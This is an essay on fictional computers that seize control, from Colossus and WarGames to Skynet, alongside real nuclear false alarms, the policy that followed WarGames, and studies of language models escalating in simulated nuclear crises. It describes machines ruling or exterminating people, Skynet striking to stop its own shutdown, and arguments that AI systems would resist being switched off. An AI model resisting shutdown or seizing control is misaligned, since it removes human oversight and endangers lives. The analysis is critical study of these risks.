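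Critics disagree about whether the film favors human autonomy or the machine's rule. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Colossus, the Forbin Project* finds the usual moral, that people should keep their autonomy even at the risk of a third world war. But according to Frame Rated's *Colossus*, Sargent said he wanted viewers to fear at first that the machine would take over, and by the end that it would not.

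### Servants and guardians: "With Folded Hands" and *I, Robot*

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) is an earlier story of this kind, without missiles. Sleek black robots called humanoids arrive in a small town. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They offer every household a free trial, and people who like the service pay for it by signing over their property. Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, says he would rather run his own business. A humanoid tells him this is impossible, because it is "no longer necessary for men to care for themselves".

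After Underhill drives through a red light, another humanoid tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings, that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that the police will become unnecessary once everyone is "completely supervised". Underhill's lodger, who invented the humanoids, tries to destroy their central brain and fails. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* recounts that when people find this protection hard to bear, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the impulse to rebel.

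The directive includes the word "obey", but the humanoids disobey any order that would let somebody come to harm. Nearly everything people enjoy carries some risk, so few orders are left for them to obey. A rule against injuring people would have been much safer, because a robot can follow it by leaving people alone, while a robot that must guard them from all harm has to watch them constantly. However, nobody would buy a robot guard that was only required not to injure people.

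Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot both to injure a human being and to allow one to come to harm through inaction. In the film *I, Robot* (2004), a manufacturer controls its robots through a central computer called VIKI, which comes to apply the law to humanity as a whole, so that injuring some people is permissible if it protects more of the others. VIKI orders the company's new household robots to confine people to their homes and attack those who resist. It explains that "some humans must be sacrificed" and "some freedoms must be surrendered".

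Customers have already brought VIKI's robots into their homes, so it doesn't need an army to give it weapons. A detective defeats it by reaching its core and injecting tiny machines that destroy it. As with HAL, people win because they can get to the hardware, which the mountain around Forbin's Colossus prevents.

Asimov had tried a gentler version of VIKI's reasoning in his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). The computers that manage the world economy in it also put humanity ahead of individuals, but by quietly getting a few troublesome people removed from their jobs.

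### Why Ultron wants people gone

Colossus, the humanoids and VIKI all decide that they must govern people, but Ultron, the program in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), decides that it must get rid of them. The engineer Tony Stark wants Ultron to keep the peace and protect the Earth from alien invaders. Instead, it escapes through the internet, builds itself an army of metal bodies and lifts a city into the sky, planning to drop it and wipe out humanity. Stark's fellow superheroes destroy the city in the air and cut Ultron off from the internet.

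Colossus and Ultron both believe that people cause wars, but only Ultron concludes that humanity must be exterminated. That conclusion also requires the premise that peace can be achieved with nobody left alive. An empty Earth would satisfy an order to prevent war if taken literally, but not an order to serve people or protect humanity. Frame Rated gives a similar example, in which an AI that must stop climate change from getting worse removes all humans.

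There is also a practical condition, because a machine that needs people to repair it would be foolish to kill them.

| Machine | Its task | Would an empty Earth satisfy it? | Can it manage without people? | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Prevent war | Yes, taken literally | No | To rule them |
| The humanoids | Serve, obey and guard people | No | Yes | To rule them |
| VIKI | Protect humanity | No | Probably | To rule them |
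| Ultron | Keep the peace | Yes, taken literally | Yes | To remove them |

The humanoids are the most useful comparison with Ultron. They could easily manage without human help, but their directive is to serve people, so without people they would have nothing to do. Colossus, by contrast, may spare humanity only because it still needs builders and technicians. It promises to end famine and disease, which suggests that it values human life for its own sake, but it also says people will defend it out of self-interest, so the promise may be a bribe.

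Ultron doesn't fit the table neatly. He resents Stark and talks about extinction as a way for life to improve, so he is partly a hostile machine and not just one with a badly worded goal. Still, a programmer could add a requirement that humanity survive, so that the goal, taken literally, no longer justified removing humanity. That requirement wouldn't protect people's freedom, and a machine with the amended goal might behave like Colossus.

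### A flop with admirers

*Colossus* reached few people when it came out. The film, which cost about $2 million to make, opened in May 1970 at one New York cinema with no publicity and took $7,473 in its first week. Universal withdrew it, changed its title and tried again, but it took only $308,828 at the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked. At about $1.50 each, that is roughly 200,000 tickets in a country of more than 200 million people.

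The film's reputation grew later. In 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the previous decade, behind *The Exorcist*. TCM's *Colossus* describes it as a box-office failure that has since developed a cult following. An academic essay, also called *Colossus*, finds its warning so obvious and implausible that it is "disarmingly ineffectual". Frame Rated calls the film a slow-burning success, though its takings do not support that description, and credits it with a Hugo Award for which it was only nominated.

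These figures make it hard to argue that the film directly changed what the public thought about computers. Cinema takings don't count people who saw it on television, as Frame Rated's reviewer remembers doing in the 1970s. The film may also have influenced other film-makers, who then reached larger audiences. Elon Musk's company xAI named its supercomputer Colossus, but this is poor evidence of the film's influence, because British codebreakers had a real computer called Colossus during the Second World War. Forbin named his machine after that computer.

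## WarGames: a computer that cannot tell a game from a war

John Badham's *WarGames* reached far more people than *Colossus* had. It earned almost $80 million in the United States and Canada in 1983, or roughly 25 million tickets at that year's prices. Both films start with a decision to give a computer control of the missiles, but WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, nearly starts a nuclear war because it is trying to finish a game, not because it wants to rule anyone.

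### How a game nearly becomes a war

The film opens with a drill that the missile crews believe is real. Two officers in an underground launch centre receive an order to fire, and each must turn a key. One refuses because he wants to hear from a person on the telephone before he kills 20 million people. Many other crews also fail to launch. John McKittrick, an engineer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, decides that the crews are the weak point and has them replaced with an automatic link to WOPR. WOPR is a computer that already runs constant simulations of nuclear war and learns from the results.

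McKittrick has a point, because crews who refuse to fire weaken deterrence. But the officer in the opening scene is also right to refuse, since there is no war.

David Lightman, a schoolboy in Seattle, is looking for new computer games. He has his computer dial one number after another in a Californian town to find other computers, and one of them offers a list of games that includes chess and "Global Thermonuclear War". The system's designer, Stephen Falken, used his dead son's name, Joshua, as the password, and David gets in by guessing it. David plays the Soviet side and aims his missiles at American cities. He doesn't know the system is WOPR, which shows his attack on NORAD's screens, where officers mistake it for a real one.

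David hangs up, but WOPR keeps playing. It fills the screens with Soviet bombers and submarines that do not exist, and the officers raise the alert level. When David asks the computer what its main goal is, it answers, "To win the game." He asks whether this is a game or real, and it replies, "What's the difference?"

WOPR has a misspecified goal as well as a mistaken picture of the world. It is harder to correct than a computer that has mistaken geese for bombers, because its goal counts a win the same whether the missiles are real or simulated. Mandel (2021) argues in *Is this a game, or is it real?* that the film plays with the distinction between game and world and questions whether it matters at all. The distinction matters a great deal to people living in the target cities, but Falken's program has no way to take that into account.

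WOPR finally displays an all-out Soviet attack. David has fetched Falken from an island off Oregon, and they persuade the general in charge to wait until the first missiles should have landed. NORAD then contacts three bases that should have been destroyed and finds the people there unharmed. If crews still worked in the launch centres, the danger would now be over. But WOPR has not finished its game and needs only the launch codes, so it starts guessing them. Nobody can log in to stop it. The staff consider unplugging it, but the computers in the missile silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and launch all the missiles.

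People built that last trap so that an attack on NORAD could not prevent a second strike. WOPR does nothing to protect itself. Nobody can overrule it for a few minutes, which makes this an AI takeover, but an odd one, because the machine wants nothing from the people it has locked out. WOPR never reaches any conclusion about humanity, and its last line is an offer to play chess. Anyone who remembers it as a computer that decided to get rid of humanity is probably thinking of Skynet.

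### From tic-tac-toe to nuclear war

Falken and David stop WOPR by getting it to play tic-tac-toe against itself. The games keep ending in draws. WOPR then runs through its plans for nuclear war, finds no winner in any of them, and gives up control of the missiles. It tells Falken that nuclear war is "a strange game" in which "the only winning move is not ..."

The part about tic-tac-toe is sound mathematics. A program can prove that the game is a draw by looking ahead to the end of every line of play and then working backward. In this position it is X's turn, and the letters mark the empty squares:

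| X | O | a |
|---|---|---|
| b | O | c |
| O | X | X |

A win for X scores 1, a draw scores 0 and a win for O scores −1. If X plays at b or c, O takes a and completes a diagonal, so both moves are worth −1. If X plays at a, O can reply at b, but X then takes c and completes the right-hand column, for a score of 1. If O replies at c instead, that blocks the column and X fills the last square, for a score of 0. O wants the lower score and replies at c, so X's move at a is worth 0. This is X's best move, so the whole position is worth 0.

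Applying the same method to every position back to the empty board gives 0 there too, so neither player can force a win. WOPR's string of draws would not prove this by itself, but tic-tac-toe has only about 255,000 possible games, so a computer can check them all.

The inference from tic-tac-toe to nuclear war is much weaker. A draw at tic-tac-toe does no harm, so it gives nobody a reason to refuse a game. Refusing to fight a war is better only if a drawn war scores worse than peace, which depends on how someone has chosen to score the outcomes. Purdue cyberTAP's *war games and grim warnings* objects that a real computer would not understand the weight of human life and would pick a winner by comparing numbers such as deaths or economic damage.

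Suppose the computer's score is the number of enemy dead minus the number of its own country's dead, in millions:

| Outcome | Enemy dead | Own dead | Enemy dead minus own dead | Own dead counted as a loss, enemy dead ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual ruin | 100 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| A "successful" first strike | 100 | 60 | +40 | −60 |

Under this scoring, peace and mutual ruin are equally good, and a strike in which the country loses 60 million people is better than both. Like Wiener's war-game machine, a computer that looked further ahead would only get better at winning on points.

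A designer might count each of the country's own deaths twice. The strike would then score 100 − 120 = −20, which is worse than peace. But a strike that killed only 40 million of the country's own people would score 100 − 80 = +20, which is better than peace. However heavily the designer weights the country's own deaths, a strike that causes few enough of them will score higher than peace as long as enemy deaths earn points. WOPR's lesson holds only if killing more of the enemy cannot cancel out losses, as in the last column. Either WOPR scored its wars in some such way, or every plan it tried happened to hurt both sides equally.

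Even the last column does not rule out a war that starts by mistake. Suppose the computer receives a warning of an attack. If it waits, the country loses 100 million people if the attack is real and nobody if it isn't. If it strikes at once, the country loses 60 million either way. A computer that counts only its own country's dead should strike when the probability that the attack is real is above 60 per cent. The decision therefore depends on how reliable the warning is.

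### False alarms at NORAD and near Moscow

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a huge Soviet missile attack that did not exist. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers had somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes the popular version, in which a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer, as a distortion, but the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats it.

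*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official explanation. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote that the display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, while radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed nothing. Warning satellites had detected no launches either. Other headquarters received data directly from these sensors, so their officers noticed the discrepancy within a minute. An emergency conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

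Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, without him on board. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews did and that bomber crews boarded their planes. The best-known story comes from a 1996 memoir by Robert Gates, who had heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski said he took a call at 3 a.m. about 2,200 incoming missiles and was a minute away from telephoning the president when another call cancelled the alarm.

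Brown found the episode reassuring on the whole, because the system's design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Seven months later, NORAD's computers gave another false alarm. The computers regularly sent messages reporting 000 missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip apparently changed some of the zeros to twos, so headquarters received reports of 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Brown warned Carter to expect more false alerts, but said that the people reading the data would prevent anything irreversible.

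The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thinks this was too optimistic. Officers might have been jumpier during a crisis, or if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time. People did catch the computer's errors in 1979 and 1980, but their radars showed no missiles and the alarms came at a fairly calm time.

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes were already working on *WarGames* when the 1979 alarm reached the newspapers. Their first idea was a story about a dying scientist and a rebellious teenager, with no computers in it. Peter Schwartz, a futurist at the Stanford Research Institute, told them about young hackers and saw how one could connect computer games with the military. According to JoBlo's *WarGames (1983) Revisited*, the writers worried that audiences would not believe a teenager could make NORAD think missiles were coming,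 but the news of the alarm made the idea easier to believe.

They still had to get David into the computer, so they asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military. The journalist Fred Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that Ware confirmed NORAD had a closed system, but said that some officer always wanted to work from home at the weekend and left a port open. Ware added that the only completely secure computer is one nobody can use.

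The writers also toured NORAD, where General James Hartinger invited them for a drink. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lasker recalls Hartinger complaining that the Defense Department kept pressing him to "get humans out of the loop" so that NORAD could move faster. The general mentioned false alarms and said he slept well because he was in charge. Lasker was recalling a conversation from decades earlier, and it fits his film well. If he remembered it correctly, McKittrick's plan was close to something real officials wanted.

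The film opened in June 1983, and President Reagan watched it that weekend. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he could not yet be sure. He later explained that he distrusted the new system and did not expect a real first strike to consist of only five missiles. Ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

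This alarm came closer to Sagan's bad case, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier and US-Soviet relations were terrible. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them, but a computer programmed to launch missiles in response to a satellite warning would have launched them.

During the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a partly automatic system called Perimeter to ensure that it could retaliate even if its leadership was destroyed. The missile silos in *WarGames* have the same purpose, and would launch automatically if NORAD's computer were shut down. Perimeter left the last step to a few officers in a deep bunker. Under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, they could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles.

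### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still influence those decisions by preparing the assessments and options that leaders read, so researchers have begun to test the models in war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

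In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each led one of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was changed learned it was an accident.

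At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The rates for each model were lower:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases, and only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 twice chose something less extreme, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" this outcome, but his main text makes clear that it did not.

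In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against a rival. When the scenario set a final turn, it reached tactical nuclear use every time and won three quarters of its games. None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line.

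Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helps restrain human leaders. The rules of his game offer a simpler explanation for at least some of the escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but there was no separate penalty for civilian deaths. A model playing to win therefore had a reason to escalate, much like the computer that earns a point for every enemy death. Some prompts for the attacking side also described its opportunity as one that might not come again.

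Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models without a contest to win or lose and got very different results. The models answered multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, including 76 basic crisis scenarios in which they had to recommend how far a country should escalate. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

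Part of the gap arises because one study counted whole games and the other counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them in each game. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it, which is still well short of 95 per cent. Both studies used GPT-5.2, so a difference between models cannot explain the whole gap. How the researchers set up the decision evidently matters a great deal.

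Neither study can establish what a model would advise in a real crisis. WOPR treats a real war as a game, but a language model playing "State Alpha" has good reason to think that nobody will die, and it may choose differently than it would in a real war. People who would never start a war also drop nuclear bombs in computer games. The studies had no human players facing the same choices, so they can't show whether people would have been more careful. Payne considers 21 games too few for firm statistics on all his findings, and newer models may behave differently.

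Jensen and colleagues tested whether a model would answer consistently. They asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the answer options, and all five responses matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike on some attempts and a non-nuclear option on others. An official who asked only once would not see that the model might give a contradictory answer the next time.

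## How WarGames reached the White House and Congress

*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and President Reagan watched it at Camp David the following evening. Fifteen months later he signed a directive on computer security, and in 1986 Congress passed the law that American prosecutors still use against hackers. Many writers credit the film with both measures. The dates make this believable, but other people had been working on both problems for years. Neither measure dealt with the film's other danger, a computer that controls the missiles.

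### The president's question

Reagan saw the film so early because Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they used to come to his parents' house for dinner and a film. Lasker told MEL Magazine that he spotted Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on a Los Angeles freeway, rang her office the next day and arranged a screening. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, remembers that everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said it could, because he had himself done what David does in one scene, using the ring-pull from a drinks can to make a free call from a payphone.

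On 8 June, Reagan was meeting cabinet members and congressmen at the White House when he put down his notes and retold the plot of WarGames. He asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey promised to find out, and a week later he told Reagan that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

By then "something like this" had come to mean a break-in. Vessey's aides asked Donald Latham, the assistant defence secretary responsible for communications and intelligence, whether an outsider could get into the military's most sensitive computers. In Kaplan's (2016) account, nobody asks him whether a computer could start a war by itself. Latham had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. According to Kaplan, he knew that the NSA had long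 been hacking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and he reasoned that those countries could someday do the same to the United States.

### The 414s go to Washington

That summer the country learned of real hackers, a group of young people from Milwaukee known as the 414s after their telephone area code. *The Story of the 414s* (Orlando, 2020) lists the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center among the places whose computers they entered.

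In *WarGames*, David has to guess WOPR's password, "Joshua". The 414s got into Los Alamos with a default password, printed in the manufacturer's manual, that the laboratory had not changed when it installed the system. They then created an account for themselves and called it "Joshua", which suggests that they knew the film, but not that it made them hackers. Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the group, traced his interest in computers to a course he had taken in seventh grade.

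A subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology called Patrick as its first witness on 26 September 1983. When a congressman asked him when he had first questioned the ethics of his hacking, he replied, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." The subcommittee's report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), records that members watched a clip from *WarGames* to illustrate how easily an unauthorised user could get into a computer.

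Patrick told the subcommittee that common sense would prevent most such break-ins without million-dollar security. Willis Ware, the RAND computer scientist who had advised the film's writers, suggested that computers should disconnect anyone who gets the password wrong three or five times. Donn Parker, a computer crime researcher, cited an estimate that 120,000 to 180,000 home computers had modems to connect them to telephone lines.

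The subcommittee only partly accepted the film's picture of the danger. It found that the greatest threat came from authorized users, although the press concentrated on hackers. Parker's examples included a bank embezzlement of $21.3 million in 1981, a far greater loss than any the subcommittee attributed to the 414s. The report groups its recommendations under nine headings, including research, training and better crime statistics, but none of them concerns the use of computers to launch weapons.

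### What NSDD-145 ordered

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984. The directive, titled *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), warns that foreign nations were already extensively using technology to break into electronic systems, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too.

The directive set different rules for three kinds of information. Agencies had to secure classified information by whatever means were necessary. They had to protect other sensitive government information in proportion to the threat and the damage its loss could do to national security. The government would encourage and advise private companies to protect their own sensitive information, and would sometimes help them do it.

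A group of cabinet members and other senior officials was to oversee the policy, and a larger committee of representatives from the armed forces and civilian departments was to work out the details. The director of the NSA became "national manager", with the power to examine government computers for weaknesses, approve security standards and equipment, and review other agencies' security budgets every year.

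Officials were arguing about the NSA's role a year before Reagan signed the directive. In September 1983 a CIA official called that role "controversial" in a note attached to a draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The NSA had prepared the first version. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could issue only computer security standards approved by the NSA's director. The final directive gave that power of approval to the cabinet-level group. Both the draft and the final directive barred the NSA from inspecting another department's facilities without that department's permission.

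These limits did not satisfy Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas. He objected to giving a spy agency meant to watch foreigners a part in Americans' daily lives. The directive's second category was broad enough to bring ordinary government records under the NSA's standards, and in 1986 the cabinet-level group issued a separate policy on sensitive but unclassified information. Brooks wrote a bill to reverse this, and Congress passed it as the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act left standards for most unclassified civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards.

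In a passage reprinted by MEL Magazine, Kaplan goes further and claims that Latham's wording would have had the NSA watch over the security of every computer in America, including personal ones. The signed directive doesn't support this, because it offers private owners only advice and help. The directive also led to a working committee, contrary to the magazine's report that privacy concerns prevented one from ever forming. That committee, the National Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Committee, published guidance on securing office computers, *NTISSAM COMPUSEC/1-87* (1987).

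### How much the film caused

*The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* (Rogoway, 2019) links to the Reagan Library's list of films as its source for the date of the viewing, and Weinberg confirms that Reagan later mentioned the film to congressmen. The evidence is weaker for Vessey's answer and the claim that it led to NSDD-145, which rest largely on interviews Kaplan conducted for his book *Dark Territory* some thirty years after the events.

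Kaplan puts the delay between Reagan's question and the directive at 15 months, while some other accounts say 18. Reagan asked the question on 8 June 1983 and the directive followed on 17 September 1984, 15 months and 9 days later, so Kaplan is right.

The CIA note of September 1983 fills in part of that gap. A member of the National Security Council staff had convened a group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, 82 days after Reagan's question, which is consistent with the question having prompted it. But the note describes the task as revising an old policy and mentions neither the film nor the question. This omission proves little, because an official writing a short cover note had no need to explain where the idea came from.

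The same official observed that including computers significantly changed the scope of Carter's policy. Reagan's question could explain why computers were added that summer, but so could the NSA's interests, since the agency wrote the draft and gained authority from the change.

Specialists already knew about the problem. Ware had published a paper about it in 1967. As BRG's *Nervous System* explains, he worried that a network is only as secure as its least secure part, so a hacker who got into an unclassified system might reach military secrets on the same network. The Congressional Research Service had also completed a 241-page study of computer security in February 1983, four months before the film opened.

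Ware told the screenwriters that their plot was possible. He was also an old friend of Latham, who had learned of the problem early, partly through him. So when the Pentagon confirmed that the film was realistic, it was relying partly on the expert who had helped make it so. Ware was right about the danger, but the confirmation was not independent. If Kaplan's account is accurate, the film brought a sixteen-year-old warning to a president who had not heard it. The film probably hastened the directive, though the NSA might well have obtained something similar without it.

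Congress was considering computer crime legislation before *WarGames* came out. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a bill in the Congress of 1979–80, and Congressman Bill Nelson had another pending in 1982. A House subcommittee held a hearing on Nelson's bill more than eight months before the film's release. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) nevertheless credits the film with the passage of an anti-hacking law that later became the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

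At that hearing, published as the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984), Roger Olsen of the Justice Department said that no federal statute dealt specifically with computer crime, so prosecutors had to fit each case into older laws on fraud or theft. One man had telephoned his former employer's computer 50 times to steal software. Olsen said there was a basis for a federal prosecution only because two of those calls had crossed a state line. But he admitted that he had no statistics to show that a new law was clearly needed.

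Congress passed its first federal law against computer crime in October 1984, and expanded it in October 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which among other things made it a crime to traffic in passwords. The change since 1982 was that computer crime got more attention. *WarGames* and the 414s both helped to bring that about, and nobody can now separate their effects, since reporters called the 414s' break-ins "the WarGames case". The 414s would have made news even without the film, because they got into a nuclear weapons laboratory, and they gave lawmakers a real case to discuss as well as a fictional teenager.

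### The warning about automatic launch

In 1983 the press asked whether the plot of *WarGames* could come true, focusing mostly on the boy who breaks into a military computer. Stephanie Schulte, a media scholar who studied the reaction, found that every major American news organisation put the question to government and military officials. Mandel quotes her calling this a "media panic". According to the film newsletter *AMMC #2*, NBC answered that nobody could play global thermonuclear war with NORAD, so viewers could "relax and enjoy the film".

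But keeping David out would have solved only half the problem. Even if NORAD had closed every telephone line and changed every password before the film began, WOPR would still have controlled the missiles and been unable to distinguish a game from a war. Something other than a hacker might have started it playing, just as the false alarm at NORAD in 1979 happened without a break-in.

Schulte's 2008 article, *The WarGames Scenario*, helps to explain why officials concentrated on hackers. She argues that the film presented computer networks as both a toy for teenagers and a weapon, and that lawmakers came to believe both the young technology and its young users needed supervision. Passwords and criminal penalties are the obvious remedies if the trouble comes from the person at the keyboard, but they would not affect an Air Force decision to remove the crews from its launch centres.

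Officials also had practical reasons to focus on hacking rather than automatic launch. The 414s were real hackers, while the United States had not given a computer control of its missiles. The NSA wanted authority over computer security and several congressmen already had bills, so they could use the film to support these efforts. The warning about automatic launch had no similar backing, although NORAD's own commander had complained, if Lasker remembers correctly, of pressure to take people out of the loop.

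David Scott Lewis, the hacker on whom the writers partly based the character David, told MEL Magazine that the film's true legacy was to put more people in the loop. The published text of NSDD-145 contains neither such an order nor the word "nuclear". One paragraph is missing from that text, and Reagan could have given other orders in secret, but Lewis offers no evidence that he did. Weinberg thinks the film reinforced Reagan's wish to be rid of nuclear weapons, but denies that any film changed his policy on them. A loyal former aide might be expected to say so, though Reagan had certainly talked about the dangers of nuclear war before 1983.

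### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Forty years later, at Camp David, President Biden also watched a film about a dangerous computer, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023). In it, an AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into firing at an enemy that isn't there, and their own torpedo comes back and sinks them. The Associated Press reported the viewing on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him, said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

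The evidence that this film affected policy is much weaker than the evidence for *WarGames*. Reagan asked a named general a question, and within three months a group was working on a related policy. For Biden, there is only a remark by one aide, Reed, made as the White House was presenting the order to the press. Reed did not credit the film with any part of the order, and he described other things that had alarmed the president, including fake images of Biden and his dog, and software that clones voices.

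The dates also weaken the case for the film's influence. Biden met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, two months before its release. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, the White House announced that it was already developing an executive order.

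## The Terminator films: what Skynet is and why it attacks

*The Terminator* opened on 26 October 1984, less than six weeks after Reagan signed NSDD-145. In the film, a defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war on its own, without anyone hacking into it, so better passwords would not have prevented the war.

The war is backstory. By 2029 the human survivors are winning, and Skynet sends a Terminator, a robot covered in living flesh, back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to John, the future leader of the resistance. John sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her. Reese becomes John's father and dies in the fight, and Sarah crushes the Terminator in a hydraulic press.

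### Two accounts of how the war began

Reese explains Skynet's motive in fewer than fifty words, reprinted in Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes*. Skynet was the military's powerful new defence computer, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". It became intelligent, "saw all people as a threat", including those on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond", choosing extermination.

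Kyle Reese doesn't explain why a computer built to fight one enemy would decide that everyone was an enemy. He is also a poor witness, because he grew up in the ruins after the war, introduces the part about Skynet's intelligence with "They say", and tells Sarah that the survivors did not know who had started the war. EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* connects the story with the spread of computers and with Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. This may explain why audiences in 1984 could believe in such a computer, but it doesn't explain why the computer attacks.

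*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) has a better-informed witness, a captured Terminator that the resistance has reprogrammed and sent back to protect the ten-year-old John. It tells Sarah that stealth bombers fitted with Cyberdyne Systems computers will fly perfectly without crews, and that Congress will then pay for Skynet. The system will go online on 4 August 1997, with people removed from decisions about strategic defence. The bombers' record is a sensible reason to trust Cyberdyne's computers to fly aircraft, but Congress can't learn from it what one would do if somebody tried to switch it off.

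Skynet then learns "at a geometric rate", which means that its knowledge multiplies by the same factor in each period. The Terminator never says how long the period is, so the phrase is less precise than it sounds. Over the 25 days before the war, Skynet's knowledge would grow by a factor of about 12 if it doubled every week, and by a factor of about 33 million if it doubled every day.

Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet launches its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterstrike will kill its enemies in the United States. Three billion people die, about half the world's population at the time.

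The attempted shutdown changes the story considerably. Reese describes an unexplained judgement about humanity, whereas the Terminator describes a system defending itself against people trying to shut it down. The two accounts are compatible, since the operators could be the threat that Skynet noticed, and anyone else who understood what it was might also try to shut it down. But someone who had seen only the 1984 film would have no reason to think anyone had tried.

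People who retell the story often leave out this step. *James Cameron tried to warn us* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), an Associated Press article about the "Skynet Day" break-in of July 2026, quotes the Terminator's dates and times but goes straight from self-awareness to the attack on Russia. A reader who knew only that summary could conclude that any computer that became conscious would start a war.

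The threat of a second strike deters an attack only if the attacker wants to avoid being hit. Skynet wants Russia to retaliate, because the Russian missiles are its best weapon against its own operators.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to protect itself. One of his examples is a chess machine that would get rid of anyone likely to unplug it. Nick Bostrom made a more general argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that some aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with so many different final goals that very different systems are likely to adopt them.

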